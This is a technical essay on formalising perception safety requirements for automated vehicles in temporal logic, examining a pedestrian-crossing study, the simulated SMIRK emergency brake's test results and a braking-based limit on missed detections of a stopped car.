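This version is almost useless. The car moves 0.56 m between frames, so there may be no frame in which d is exactly 50, and the formula then holds vacuously. It also says nothing about a pedestrian who reaches the crossing when the car is 40 m away. A range solves both problems:

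G ( (0 ≤ d ≤ 50 ∧ near) → reported )

Now the component must report the pedestrian in every frame, which is stricter than the team intended. The requirement on missed frames relaxes it. Let "miss" be true in a frame where the pedestrian is near, the car is within 50 m and the component doesn't report them. Counting time in frames, the relaxed requirement is

G ( miss → G[1,4] ¬miss )

In words, after a miss there is no miss in the next four frames. The position requirement becomes

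G ( (0 ≤ d ≤ 50 ∧ near ∧ reported) → error ≤ 0.5 )

A network that never reports a pedestrian would satisfy the position formula, so the specification must also include the formula on misses. As with the stop signs, a tester has to evaluate both formulas for each pedestrian separately.

Counting in frames ties the requirement to the frame rate. At 30 frames a second, the four frames after a miss last 0.13 s. If the overloaded computer processes only 15 frames a second, the formula stays the same but those four frames last 0.27 s. The team tolerates misses because computing power is limited, so a time bound in seconds would be safer.

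### One miss in five frames

The formula says the same as "at most one miss in any five consecutive frames". Suppose that some window of five frames contains two misses. The later miss comes at most four frames after the earlier one, so the formula is false. Conversely, suppose that the formula is false. Then some miss has another miss one to four frames after it, and a window of five frames contains both. (The recording must have at least five frames for such a window to exist.)

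Real-time systems engineers use this kind of constraint for computing tasks that may occasionally miss a deadline. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) defines it as at most m misses in any window of k consecutive jobs. Here, m is 1 and k is 5.

The English sentence doesn't mention a sliding window, though. A tester could divide the recording into separate blocks of five frames and allow one miss in each. The network could then miss two frames in a row, the last of one block and the first of the next, and still pass. Another tester could read "1 in 5" as an average of 20% over the whole approach. At a constant 60 km/h, the car covers the last 50 m in 3 s, or 90 frames, so the network could miss 18 consecutive frames and still pass.

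| Reading of "1 in 5" | Longest permitted run of misses | Duration | Travel at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| In any five consecutive frames | 1 frame | 0.03 s | 0.6 m |
| In each separate block of five | 2 frames | 0.07 s | 1.1 m |
| On average over the 3 s approach | 18 frames | 0.6 s | 10 m |

All three readings allow the same total of 18 misses in 90 frames, so they can't be told apart from a test report that gives only the miss rate. If the 18 misses come at the start, the component first reports the pedestrian at 40 m instead of 50 m. A car that brakes at 5.6 m/s² still stops in time. A car that brakes at 2.8 m/s² needs the full 50 m, so it reaches the crossing at 27 km/h unless it brakes harder than planned.

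The average also depends on the period. According to *Pedestrian Motion State Estimation From 2D Pose* (2021), pedestrians in the JAAD video dataset stay in view for 140 frames on average. An average miss rate of 20% over 140 frames permits 28 consecutive misses, during which a car at 60 km/h travels almost 16 m.

Plain STL has no operator for counting frames. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore add one, C, which requires a condition to hold for at least a given total time within an interval. Starting from the frame in which the car comes within 50 m, the average becomes

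C[0,89] reported, for a total of at least 72 frames

STL can express such totals for a fixed number of frames, because a formula can list every forbidden combination, so Chen and colleagues' claim that it cannot express them at all is too strong. The list is short for one miss in five frames. For the average, a straightforward list would name every set of 19 missed frames out of 90, which is about 10¹⁹ sets.

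Only the sliding window fits the team's reason. The next component ignores changes that last a single frame, so it presumably reacts to two misses in a row, which the other readings allow. But the same reason equally supports a weaker rule that only forbids consecutive misses. Under that rule, the network could miss the pedestrian in every second frame. Gauerhof and colleagues don't explain why they chose five frames. A combined rule might work better, such as the example in *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) of at most two misses in ten, but never two in a row. A physically justified number would have to come from the vehicle's dynamics, as in the later case of a stopped car ahead.

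### Which pedestrians count

The vehicle requirement concerns a pedestrian who "is crossing", while the component requirement covers anyone "on or close to the crossing". The team defines "close" as within one metre and assumes that everyone that close intends to cross. This roughly matches UK rules. According to *pedestrian cycle and equestrian crossings*, drivers at a zebra crossing should give way to people waiting and must give way once someone has moved onto the crossing.

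Gauerhof and colleagues call their assumption conservative, since the car will sometimes stop for a person who is only standing there. They suggest that predicting pedestrians' paths could avoid some of these stops, for example by excluding people who are walking away. But the rule also relies on nobody farther away crossing before the car arrives, and this is not conservative. If a pedestrian is 4 m from the crossing when the car is 50 m away, and walks towards the crossing at 1.4 m/s, they come within one metre of it after 2.1 s. By then the car is 14 m from the crossing, and even full braking at 8 m/s² takes 17.4 m. All the formulas can hold on this run, because the pedestrian doesn't count until they are within one metre, when the car can no longer stop before the crossing.

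The one-metre rule also conflicts with the position bound. Suppose a pedestrian waits 0.8 m from the crossing and the network reports them at 1.2 m. The requirement permits this 0.4 m error. But if the component that plans braking applies the same one-metre limit to reported positions, it does not react to this pedestrian. To avoid this, it would have to react to anyone reported within 1.5 m.

### Hidden pedestrians, matches and false reports

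None of the three component requirements mentions occlusion. If a parked van hides a pedestrian completely, no camera can see them, yet the formula still requires a report. An engineer could assume that at least half of the pedestrian is visible and have the car approach more slowly where a van blocks the view.

An earlier paper from the same collaboration, *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019), requires the network to detect pedestrians when "C%" of the person is occluded and limits false detections to "FP%" per frame. It writes the requirement as a contract but gives no values for C and FP. The 2020 paper gives numbers for distance, misses and position, but sets no limit for occlusion or false detections.

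To measure a position error, a tester also needs to know which point on the pedestrian defines their position. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) suggest labelling the part of the body closest to the roadway in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. If the network reports the centre of the bounding box instead, a person 0.6 m wide produces an error of 0.3 m even when the box is perfect, which is more than half of the 50 cm allowed.

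The same guidance gives "within 5 pixels of actual position" as an example of a position requirement. Measured in metres, this bound tightens as the car approaches. In an image 1,280 pixels wide with a 90° field of view, 5 pixels correspond to 39 cm sideways at 50 m but only 8 cm at 10 m. An error in pixels also doesn't directly measure how far away the pedestrian is.

A tester has to match reported boxes to labelled pedestrians before comparing their positions. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, point out that it doesn't measure location as a distance, in either metres or pixels. If the reported box for a person 0.6 m wide is the right size but 0.3 m too far to one side, the intersection over union is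 one third. With the common threshold of one half, the tester records both a missed pedestrian and a false detection, although the error is well within 50 cm.

Whether a frame counts as a missed detection also depends on the threshold for the network's confidence. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) counts a frame as a momentary miss if the confidence drops to 90% or less of its value in the previous frame, while both neighbouring frames score at least 0.5. A dip from 0.95 to 0.85 would qualify, although a system that reports everything above 0.5 would still report the object.

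The opposite requirement, that the car should not stop at a crossing unnecessarily, appears in the 2020 paper, but the team sets it aside. None of the formulas therefore limits false reports. In their stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues limit the probability of a false sign to less than 1% in each frame. If a pedestrian detector had a rate of 1% and errors in different frames were independent, it would report at least one imaginary pedestrian in 60% of 90-frame approaches. Two in a row would occur in fewer than 1% of them. Since the next component ignores single-frame changes, a suitable formula is

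G ( false report → G[1,1] ¬false report )

A lamp post that the network mistakes for a pedestrian in one frame probably looks much the same in the next, so false reports will last longer than they would if errors in successive frames were independent.

### Trying the requirements on recorded drives

Gauerhof and colleagues trained a network on the JAAD dataset. Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2016) compiled it for *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* to study how pedestrians and drivers respond to each other. It contains 346 short clips from cameras behind the windscreen, mostly filmed in the Ukrainian town of Kremenchuk.

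For the distance requirement, the team calculated the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-detection rates. It was 29.03% for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 46.78% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. For pedestrians of 100 to 200 pixels, it rose from 7.96% when they were fully visible to 25.72% when more than three quarters of the body was hidden, so the treatment of occlusion affects the result considerably. *Is the Pedestrian going to Cross?* (2018) reports about 72,000 partially and 46,000 heavily occluded boxes among JAAD's 390,000.

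These miss rates probably don't measure how often pedestrians 50 m away are missed. Kotseruba and colleagues used wide-angle cameras, and most of their clips are 1,280 pixels wide. If the field of view was 90°, an adult 1.75 m tall would be 22 pixels high at 50 m, far below the 50-pixel minimum. The group between 50 and 75 pixels would have been 15 to 22 m away, closer than the 25 m the car needs to brake. The team itself found that most pedestrians in JAAD are very close to the car and judged the dataset unsuitable for its distance requirement. Smaller pedestrians do appear in the datasets that *Descriptor* compares, where more than 35% of the labelled people are at most 29 pixels tall.

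The team did not test the requirement on missed frames. JAAD's labels follow each pedestrian from frame to frame, but the team had no processing pipeline that could produce the evidence. A monitor could evaluate the five-frame formula on the network's stored output alone, but that output would not show misses caused by an overloaded computer, which are the misses the requirement was meant to allow. Hawkins and colleagues similarly argue that engineers can test real-time targets meaningfully only on the integrated component.

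The paper also gives no result for the 50 cm bound. JAAD's bounding boxes give positions in the image but not on the road, and the dataset was filmed with single-lens cameras, whereas the car in the scenario has a stereo camera. The team still considered its image format requirement satisfied because the resolutions were compatible. Compatible resolution is enough for finding pedestrians in an image, but not for measuring distance by comparing two views.

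JAAD's labels don't match the one-metre rule either. As *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) explains, a pedestrian counts as crossing only if their path intersects the approaching car's. The formula covers someone waiting at the kerb, but they may be labelled "not crossing" in JAAD, so a tester would have to relabel the clips.

The other gaps concern the training data, for which the team wrote 14 further requirements. JAAD has no clips from the UK and no pelican crossings (British crossings with push-button signals). The team also found no fog, running pedestrians or people with disabilities in it, and no evidence that anyone had checked the boxes against the ground truth. Under one of the data requirements, a box may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. For a person 10 pixels wide in the image, the tolerance is one pixel.

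Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that a public dataset such as JAAD cannot satisfy their requirements, though it can help to refine them. The developers of the SMIRK emergency brake later reused the paper's bounds.

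## The SMIRK emergency brake: from hazard workshop to test results

SMIRK is an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. A Swedish group of researchers and engineering companies built it as open-source software, so anyone can inspect the code and the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents the whole path from a hazard workshop to numerical requirements and test results. Borg's team adopted the limits of 50 cm and one miss in five frames from Gauerhof and colleagues' crossing study and tested both, which Gauerhof's team had not done.

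SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead, and its software calculates the time to collision for each. If it is less than 4 s, the software passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a neural network that finds objects in images. If YOLOv5 detects a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The anomaly detector is a second neural network, which compresses and reconstructs that part of the image. It reconstructs familiar content well, so if the reconstruction error is large, the software treats the content as unfamiliar and discards the detection. The software then applies a few hand-written rules, such as rejecting pedestrians that appear to be in the air. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes with full force.

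### Two hazards with different ratings

All the partner organisations took part in the HARA workshop, where they identified two hazards:

| Hazard | Severity | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian: SMIRK fails to brake for a pedestrian | Very high | High, because the driver can brake |
| Ghost braking: SMIRK brakes when it should not | High, possibly fatal | Very low, because the driver cannot counteract the braking |

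Borg and colleagues assign no ASIL, and RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, puts compliance with ISO 26262 outside the project's scope. The ratings still allow a rough comparison if we assume both hazards have the highest exposure, E4. A missed pedestrian, read as S3 and C1, then gets ASIL B. Ghost braking, with C3, gets ASIL C if its severity is S2 and ASIL D if it is S3. Ghost braking gets the stricter level in both cases, although SMIRK is meant to prevent collisions with pedestrians.

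This ranking depends on whether the driver is paying attention. An emergency brake matters most when the driver is looking elsewhere, and missing a pedestrian is then an ASIL D hazard, as in the earlier town street example. One argument for the workshop's ratings is that a missed pedestrian leaves the driver no worse off than in a car without SMIRK, while ghost braking creates a new danger. But that danger comes mainly from vehicles behind, and SMIRK's operational design domain excludes all other traffic.

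### One formula for each direction

The system requirement is that SMIRK starts emergency braking "if and only if" it is in "imminent" danger of hitting a pedestrian. Let ttc be the time to collision in seconds, and let "pedestrian" be true while the object ahead is a pedestrian. If "imminent" means a time to collision under 4 s, the two directions become

G ( (ttc < 4 ∧ pedestrian) → F[0, 0.1 s] braking )

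G ( braking → (ttc < 4 ∧ pedestrian) )

A missed pedestrian violates the first formula, and ghost braking violates the second. The English sentence contains no deadline, so the 0.1 s is an addition, equal to one frame at SMIRK's rate of 10 images a second.

The second formula is wrong, because a perfect emergency stop violates it. At 70 km/h, the highest speed in SMIRK's operational design domain, a car is 78 m from a standing pedestrian when the time to collision reaches 4 s. After one second of braking at 8 m/s², the car is 62 m away and has slowed to 11.4 m/s, so the time to collision has risen to 5.4 s. The formula would require SMIRK to release the brakes. The original sentence avoids this problem because it concerns only when SMIRK "shall commence" braking. Let "start" be true only in the frame in which braking begins:

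G ( start → (ttc < 4 ∧ pedestrian) )

The requirement needs both formulas, because a system that never brakes satisfies this one on every run, and a system that brakes for every object satisfies the first.

Borg and colleagues then split the requirement into two for the perception component. For the "if" direction, the component must identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under 4 s. For the "only if" direction, it must reject "false positive input that does not resemble the training data". This second requirement is weaker than the original "only if" condition, because it doesn't require the component to reject a mannequin on the road that closely resembles the pedestrians in the training data.

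It is also hard to formalise, because resemblance to training data isn't a property of anything on the road. SMIRK's own measure is the reconstruction error, with a threshold of 0.004. A formula such as "always, if the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004, reject the detection" would hold by construction, since the software does exactly that, and it would provide no evidence about ghost braking. A useful version refers to the ground truth instead:

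G ( (ttc < 4 ∧ ¬pedestrian) → ¬identified )

The team took the 4 s threshold from an earlier research system on which they modelled SMIRK, and confirmed it by calculating braking distances at different speeds. The threshold leaves a wide margin, since a car braking from 70 km/h at 8 m/s² stops within 24 m, a distance it would cover in 1.2 s without braking. At that speed, SMIRK could start braking 2.8 s later, minus the time the brakes need to build up force.

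### Six performance requirements

Six more requirements set numerical targets for the component's performance. They apply to pedestrians on or close to the road when the time to collision is under 4 s.

| Requirement | Can a formula for a single run express it? |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93% | No, it is a share of many images |
| Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m | No, for the same reason |
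| Produce at most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | No, for the same reason |
| In 99% of sequences of five images, miss no pedestrian within 80 m in more than 20% of the images | Only the part about one sequence |
| Place pedestrians within 80 m to within 50 cm | Yes, as a magnitude bound |
| Process at least 10 images a second | Yes, as a time bound of 0.1 s per image |

The limit of 80 m roughly matches the 78 m that a car at 70 km/h covers in 4 s, but the operational design domain also includes people running at up to 15 km/h. If someone runs towards the car at that speed, the time to collision falls below 4 s at 94 m. Between 94 m and 80 m, the general requirement to identify pedestrians applies, but none of the numerical limits does.

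Under the fourth requirement, the crossing study's rule, G (miss → G[1,4] ¬miss), must hold in only 99% of five-frame windows. Like Hawkins's 95% of stop-sign frames, this percentage is calculated over a whole test set, so it doesn't show how failures are distributed among pedestrians. SMIRK's final test set contains about 152,000 such windows, so about 1,520 can violate the rule. An average run shows the pedestrian in about 110 images, so the component could miss 14 people from beginning to end and still meet the requirement.

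The rule also had a different purpose in the crossing study, where the next component ignored changes that lasted a single frame. SMIRK can start braking after a single accepted image. An isolated miss at the start of an approach delays braking by 0.1 s, or 1.9 m at 70 km/h, which hardly matters with 2.8 s to spare. For missed pedestrians, a deadline for the first accepted detection would fit this design better:

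G ( (ttc < 4 ∧ pedestrian) → F[0,T] accepted )

False detections need a stricter limit than in the crossing study, because a single one can trigger full braking.

### Tests with and without the anomaly detector

The team generated its images in the simulator with eight human figures and five geometric shapes, such as cones and cubes. It used three figures and the cylinder for development, and two figures and two shapes for internal tests. The final verification set contained a woman in business clothes, a boy, a male road worker, cubes and pyramids. Engineers who had not helped develop the network ran the final verification on 208,884 images, of which 202,712 showed a pedestrian. Most of the limits apply only within 80 m, which leaves 158,066 images.

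| Measure | Limit as worded | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

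Neither version meets all the requirements as worded. The network alone produces too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector solves that problem, but then too many windows contain repeated misses.

The misses were clustered. With the anomaly detector, the component missed the pedestrian in about 2% of the relevant images. If these misses had been independent, about 0.4% of the windows would have contained two or more misses, but the actual share was six times as high.

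SMIRK easily met the two remaining requirements. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the median was 1.0 cm. These are probably errors in sideways position, because a single camera doesn't measure distance directly. The slowest image took 51.6 ms to process, about half the permitted time.

The names of some of these percentages are slightly misleading. Accuracy is the number of correct detections divided by the number of all images, including about 5,900 without a pedestrian, so even a perfect network would reach only 96.3%. Borg and colleagues define a miss as a pedestrian for whom the network reports no box at all, but their counts do not match this definition. Correct detections and misses add up to exactly 202,712, the number of images with a pedestrian, so a badly placed box must count as both a miss and a false detection.

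For the same reason, 0.015% is not a rate of ghost braking. The anomaly detector rejected every geometric shape. The 23 false detections that remained within 80 m were poorly fitting boxes around real pedestrians, for whom braking would have been correct.

### How one hazard grows as the other shrinks

The anomaly detector removed 307 false detections within 80 m, almost all of them pyramids. But it also discarded 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 m of the car.

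Most of the loss concerned one figure, the road worker, whose misses at all distances rose from 54 to 2,600. Misses rose from 74 to 87 for the woman, and from 4,126 to 4,329 for the boy, mostly beyond 80 m. Each figure appears in roughly 29,000 of the images within 50 m, so the detector discarded nearly 9% of the worker's, which exceeds the 7% limit for missed pedestrians at that range. The overall result of 3.2% is within the limit because it averages the worker with two figures whom the component nearly always detected. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately only for the boy, whose results they considered the most troublesome.

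The problem is at least partly explained by the development set, which contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and no road workers. The detector is meant to reject inputs unlike its training data, and a person in work clothes probably differs from that data. But road workers are more likely than most people to be standing on a country road. The internal tests did not reveal the problem because their two figures also wore casual or business clothes. In those tests, the detector reduced false detections within 80 m from 444 to 13 and increased misses only from 173 to 193.

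A further design rule, which the team calls "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", could make each wrong rejection worse. Once the detector has rejected an object, the software ignores it in all later images, written as G (rejected → G rejected). This prevents ghost braking when a pyramid happens to look human in one image out of many, but it also means that wrongly rejecting a road worker in one image can cancel every later detection of him. At speeds above 45 km/h, SMIRK first examines a standing pedestrian more than 50 m away, where the detector discarded no correct detections in the tests. At lower speeds, the first image falls within the range where it discarded some.

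The network's confidence threshold involves the same trade-off. The team set it to 0.448, the value that gave 0.1% false detections per image on part of the development data. A higher threshold would mean fewer false detections but more misses. Adjusting either threshold reduces one hazard only by increasing the other, so choosing a value requires judging which hazard is worse. The workshop's ratings favour avoiding ghost braking, with the driver as the fallback. The same thresholds would be hard to defend in a car without an attentive driver.

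SMIRK could ease the conflict by using the 2.8 s it has to spare at 70 km/h to examine several images before braking. It could require, say, detections in four out of five images. Isolated false detections would then no longer trigger the brakes, and an isolated rejection would not necessarily prevent braking. This would help less with errors that persist from one image to the next.

### 99% in the requirement, 97% in the check

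The requirement on sequences is a 99% success rate, so at most 1% of windows may contain two or more misses. The results table in the same paper sets the limit at 3%. With the anomaly detector, 3,499 of 152,090 windows (2.3%) had two or more misses, which is within the table's limit but more than twice the requirement's. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

They don't explain the difference or derive either number from the car's braking or the hazard ratings. An earlier draft of *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* already has the 99% wording. The internal tests could not expose the mismatch because their result of 0.24% meets both limits. In two formal inspections, reviewers from the partner organisations checked the requirements and the data specification for errors, but not the test results.

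The front page of the project's repository has no correction. Ecosyste.ms' *smirk*, an entry in a catalogue of research software, lists version 0.99 from June 2022 as the current version and shows no open issues. When the catalogue last checked, nobody had changed the code for more than two years. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, a page by the national AI centre that hosts the images, still describes the evidence as "proof that SMIRK's ML component has achieved its safety goals", which is incorrect for the requirement on sequences as it stands.

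Changing one of the two numbers would fix the mismatch on paper, but someone would have to justify the choice. An easy way to prevent the mismatch is to have the test program read its limit from the same formula that the requirements document uses.

### Braking at once and still hitting the pedestrian

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in the simulator. They selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, direction and appearance, so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. Another 13 scenarios used geometric shapes. SMIRK braked for all 25 pedestrians and for none of the shapes, and repeat runs with the numerical settings varied by up to 10% also passed. Four of the 25 scenarios featured the road worker, and a weakness that affects about one image in eleven can easily go undetected in four runs.

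In all 25 scenarios, braking began in the same frame in which the radar first reported a time to collision under 4 s. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them:

- At 16 m/s (58 km/h), with a pedestrian running towards the car from 20 m away, the impact speed was 15.99 m/s.
- At 11 m/s (40 km/h), with a pedestrian 15 m away, the impact speed was 3.11 m/s.

Both runs count as passed, because the requirement is to start braking and SMIRK did. The requirement does not mention the result of braking.

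With immediate braking at 8 m/s², the car would have slowed to about 3.4 m/s before the impact in the first run, and in the second it would have stopped after 7.6 m, well short of the pedestrian. The actual braking force probably arrived late, either because the radar needed time to report the pedestrian or because the brakes took time to respond. The recorded delay of 0.0 s includes neither delay, since it runs only from the radar's report to the start of braking.

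No car can satisfy G ¬collision, the requirement never to collide, if a person steps out 5 m ahead. The requirement needs an assumption about the distance available, as in a contract. Suppose it forbids a collision only when immediate full braking would prevent one. The first run would satisfy this version, because the car needs 16 m and 2 s to stop and the pedestrian runs 6 m in that time, so the 20 m gap is 2 m too short. The second run would violate it. A separate requirement could limit impact speed in unavoidable collisions, and the first run would almost certainly violate that one. Borg and colleagues mention both avoiding a collision and reducing its severity when they explain the system requirement, but neither aim became a pass criterion.

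The other 23 runs ended without contact, with closest distances of 1 to 36 m. The results list closest distances of 32 m and 33 m for two scenarios planned with the pedestrian less than 25 m away. This is impossible if the runs followed the plan, so some rows of the results probably belong to other scenarios.

### A clear day, an empty road and one pedestrian

SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately small. The car drives on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands upright and either stays still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. RISE forbids any use in real vehicles.

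The images for the network tests cover an even narrower range of situations, because the simulated car was parked while the pedestrians moved. A person crossing in front of a parked car is not on a collision course, so the condition that the time to collision is under 4 s was false in most of the images, and the six performance requirements, taken literally, hold vacuously there. The team sensibly counted these images anyway. But a pedestrian moves at most 0.4 m between two images, while a car at 70 km/h covers 1.9 m, so successive images from a parked car are more alike than those from a moving car, and errors probably last longer.

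Occlusion is also largely untested. The pedestrians labelled "occluded" in the results are cut off by the edge of the picture, not hidden behind something like a parked van. Even with this mild occlusion, the network alone missed 16% of them, and adding the anomaly detector raised that to 22%. A pedestrian at the edge of the picture is usually close to the car and may be about to step in front of it.

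The evidence on ghost braking is the most limited. The data set has 4,928 scenarios with people and 100 with shapes, and the simulator includes only objects that someone has added. On a real road, the network would see signs, bushes, animals and shadows. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this gap but leave open how to specify such counterexamples for simulated data. They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape a simple spherical one, and accept that more realistic signatures could have changed the system tests.

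The main addition since then is MoreSMIRK, a data set that extends the simulated crossings to several pedestrians at once. Its crossings form a systematic catalogue, so that a program can identify and classify similar situations in recordings of real traffic. SMIRK would need new requirements for such scenes. Its formulas would have to refer to "each pedestrian" instead of "the pedestrian", and the rule about anomalies would have to specify which person the detector has rejected. Otherwise, rejecting one person could cause SMIRK to ignore everyone on the road.

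## A stopped car ahead: how many missed detections cause a crash

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) derived a limit on missed frames from how the car brakes, which neither the crossing study nor SMIRK had done. They did this for one simple hazard, running into a stopped car. They find the crossing study's example compelling, but it offers no general way to derive a detector requirement from a vehicle requirement. Their own safety-case template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), connects the two through "hazardous misperception patterns", each of which pairs a driving situation with the sequences of errors that cause a crash in it.

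The example is an automated car driving in a small German city in clear summer daylight, with a top speed of 40 km/h (11.11 m/s). Its lidar produces 10 frames a second, and a neural network called PointPillars detects cars, pedestrians and cyclists in them. A tracker links the detections from frame to frame and keeps an object in its list through short gaps in detection. A stopped car is ahead, at the distance where the automated car has to start braking to stop comfortably. An error is a frame in which PointPillars doesn't report the stopped car.

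### From braking distance to 14 misses

This car brakes comfortably at 2.01 m/s², so stopping from 11.11 m/s takes 30.7 m. The driving policy adds a 4 m gap, which means braking has to start 34.7 m from the stopped car. The braking lasts 5.5 s, or 55 frames.

Now suppose that the tracker loses the stopped car during the approach. The road ahead appears to be free, and in the worst case the car accelerates at 3.02 m/s². When the detection returns, the car can brake at no more than 2.86 m/s². Let u be its speed when the interruption begins and τ the length of the interruption in seconds. A collision is unavoidable if the distance left is shorter than the distance needed to stop:

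u²/4.02 + 4 − uτ − 1.51τ² < (u + 3.02τ)²/5.72

The first two terms give the distance to the stopped car when the interruption begins, and the next two subtract the distance covered during it. Over all values of u, the shortest harmful interruption lasts 0.48 s and begins at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). This matches the result Salay and colleagues obtained from physics and simulation. They place the start of this interruption 19.65 m from the stopped car, but the equation gives 15.06 m. At that point the moving car has driven 19.65 m since it began to brake, so the paper probably gives the distance driven instead of the distance left.

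At 10 frames a second, 0.48 s rounds up to 5 frames. The tracker bridges 9 missed frames before it drops an object, so PointPillars has to miss the stopped car at least 9 + 5 = 14 times to cause a crash.

The number 14 is specific to this car. With emergency braking at 8 m/s², as in the earlier examples, the shortest harmful interruption would be 0.93 s and the count 19. It is also sensitive to details of the tracker:

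- Salay and colleagues write that the tracker takes nine consecutive missed frames to lose an object. If the object disappears with the ninth miss, and not after it, 13 misses are enough.
- Many trackers report a lost object again only after several new detections. *Albireo* (2026), which describes an object detection system for video, warns that an object can therefore vanish from the output for several frames around a short gap. If this tracker needed three detections, 12 misses would be enough.
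- A tracker can only bridge gaps for an object it already has. If the car turns a corner at 24 km/h and a stopped car stands 15 m ahead, five misses are enough.

The third case is the most serious because it contradicts the claim that fewer than 14 misses are always harmless. A requirement based on this number needs the assumption that the tracker already has a track for the stopped car when the approach begins.

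### Too weak or too cautious

Let "miss" be true in a frame where the detector doesn't report the stopped car, and number the frames of the approach from 0 to 54. One candidate property rules out 14 misses in a row:

G[0,41] F[0,13] ¬miss

In words, every stretch of 14 frames contains at least one detection. The other candidate rules out 14 misses in total, which calls for the counting operator C from the crossing example:

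C[0,54] ¬miss, for a total of at least 42 frames

In plain STL, the list of forbidden combinations would have more than four trillion entries. Salay and colleagues avoid this problem by not committing to a specification language. They sketch their definitions in first-order logic, where counting is easier.

| Misses during one approach | No 14 in a row | Fewer than 14 in total | Does the car crash? |
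|---|---|---|---|
| Every second frame | Satisfied | Violated | No, the tracker never loses the stopped car |
| Two separate groups of nine | Satisfied | Violated | No, the tracker bridges both |
| 13 misses, one detection, 13 misses | Satisfied | Violated | Yes, if they come at a bad moment |
| 14 in a row at the worst moment | Violated | Violated | Yes |

The third row shows that the first property is too weak. Suppose the first group of 13 misses interrupts braking at 8 m/s, 20 m from the stopped car. The tracker bridges nine of the misses, so the interruption lasts 0.4 s, which is harmless by itself. The single detection between the groups restores the stopped car's track for 1 s, during which the moving car brakes as hard as it can. The second group then interrupts braking for another 0.4 s, and the moving car hits the stopped one at about 17 km/h.

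The second property is cautious. Provided that the tracker has the stopped car from the start, no approach with fewer than 14 misses ends in a crash, but many approaches with more are harmless. Salay and colleagues choose this one because their argument needs a pattern that covers every crash. If the pattern also includes harmless approaches, the estimated risk is too high, which is acceptable in a safety case. If it leaves out some crashes, the estimate may be too low. (The crossing study's limit of one miss in five frames is stricter than both properties, since it allows at most 11 misses in 55 frames.)

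A property between the two would count the frames in which the tracker has lost the car. Let "lost" be true when the current frame and the nine before it are all misses. Fewer than five such frames are allowed:

C[0,54] ¬lost, for a total of at least 51 frames

This version permits the two harmless patterns in the table and forbids the two dangerous ones. A tester can check it using only the detector's output, but has to rewrite it whenever the tracker changes.

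### A risk budget for one hazard

The top claim in ISCaP is an upper limit on the probability that a crash caused by misperception occurs at a randomly chosen moment of driving. Engineers divide this limit among the hazardous misperception patterns and reserve a remainder for crashes that no pattern covers. Salay and colleagues mention a US list of pre-crash scenarios as a possible basis for the remainder. The list covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%.

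The share for each pattern is the product of how often the situation occurs, how often the errors occur in that situation, and how often the two together end in a crash. For the stopped car, the team sets the last of these to 1, so every approach with 14 or more misses counts as a crash.

To estimate how often the errors occur, the team tested PointPillars on frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset recorded around Karlsruhe. They separated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 m, because they expected more misses there. If each frame is missed with probability p, independently of all the others, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is the binomial sum

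Σ (55 choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of 14 or more misses in an approach | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of such scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |

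Weighting the two probabilities by the shares in the last row gives 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for 89% of this probability, although the detector missed a smaller share of frames in them. Their upper bound is higher only because the test data includes just 67 frames of them. More test data would lower the estimate even if the detector stayed the same.

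The upper bound on the miss rate is doubtful because the 67 frames contain only three misses (a rate of 0.045), too few for the normal approximation that the team used. The exact binomial method gives an upper bound of about 0.155 instead of 0.110. With that bound, the probability of 14 or more misses in a crowded scene rises to 3.7%, and the overall risk is 16 times as high.

### What 0.008 crashes an hour means

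Salay and colleagues assume that intersections are 500 m apart and that the car meets a stopped car at each one. The car travels 1.11 m per frame, so one frame in 450 ends an approach to a stopped car. Multiplying this fraction by the risk per approach gives a risk of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state, where a state is a snapshot of the drive taken once per frame.

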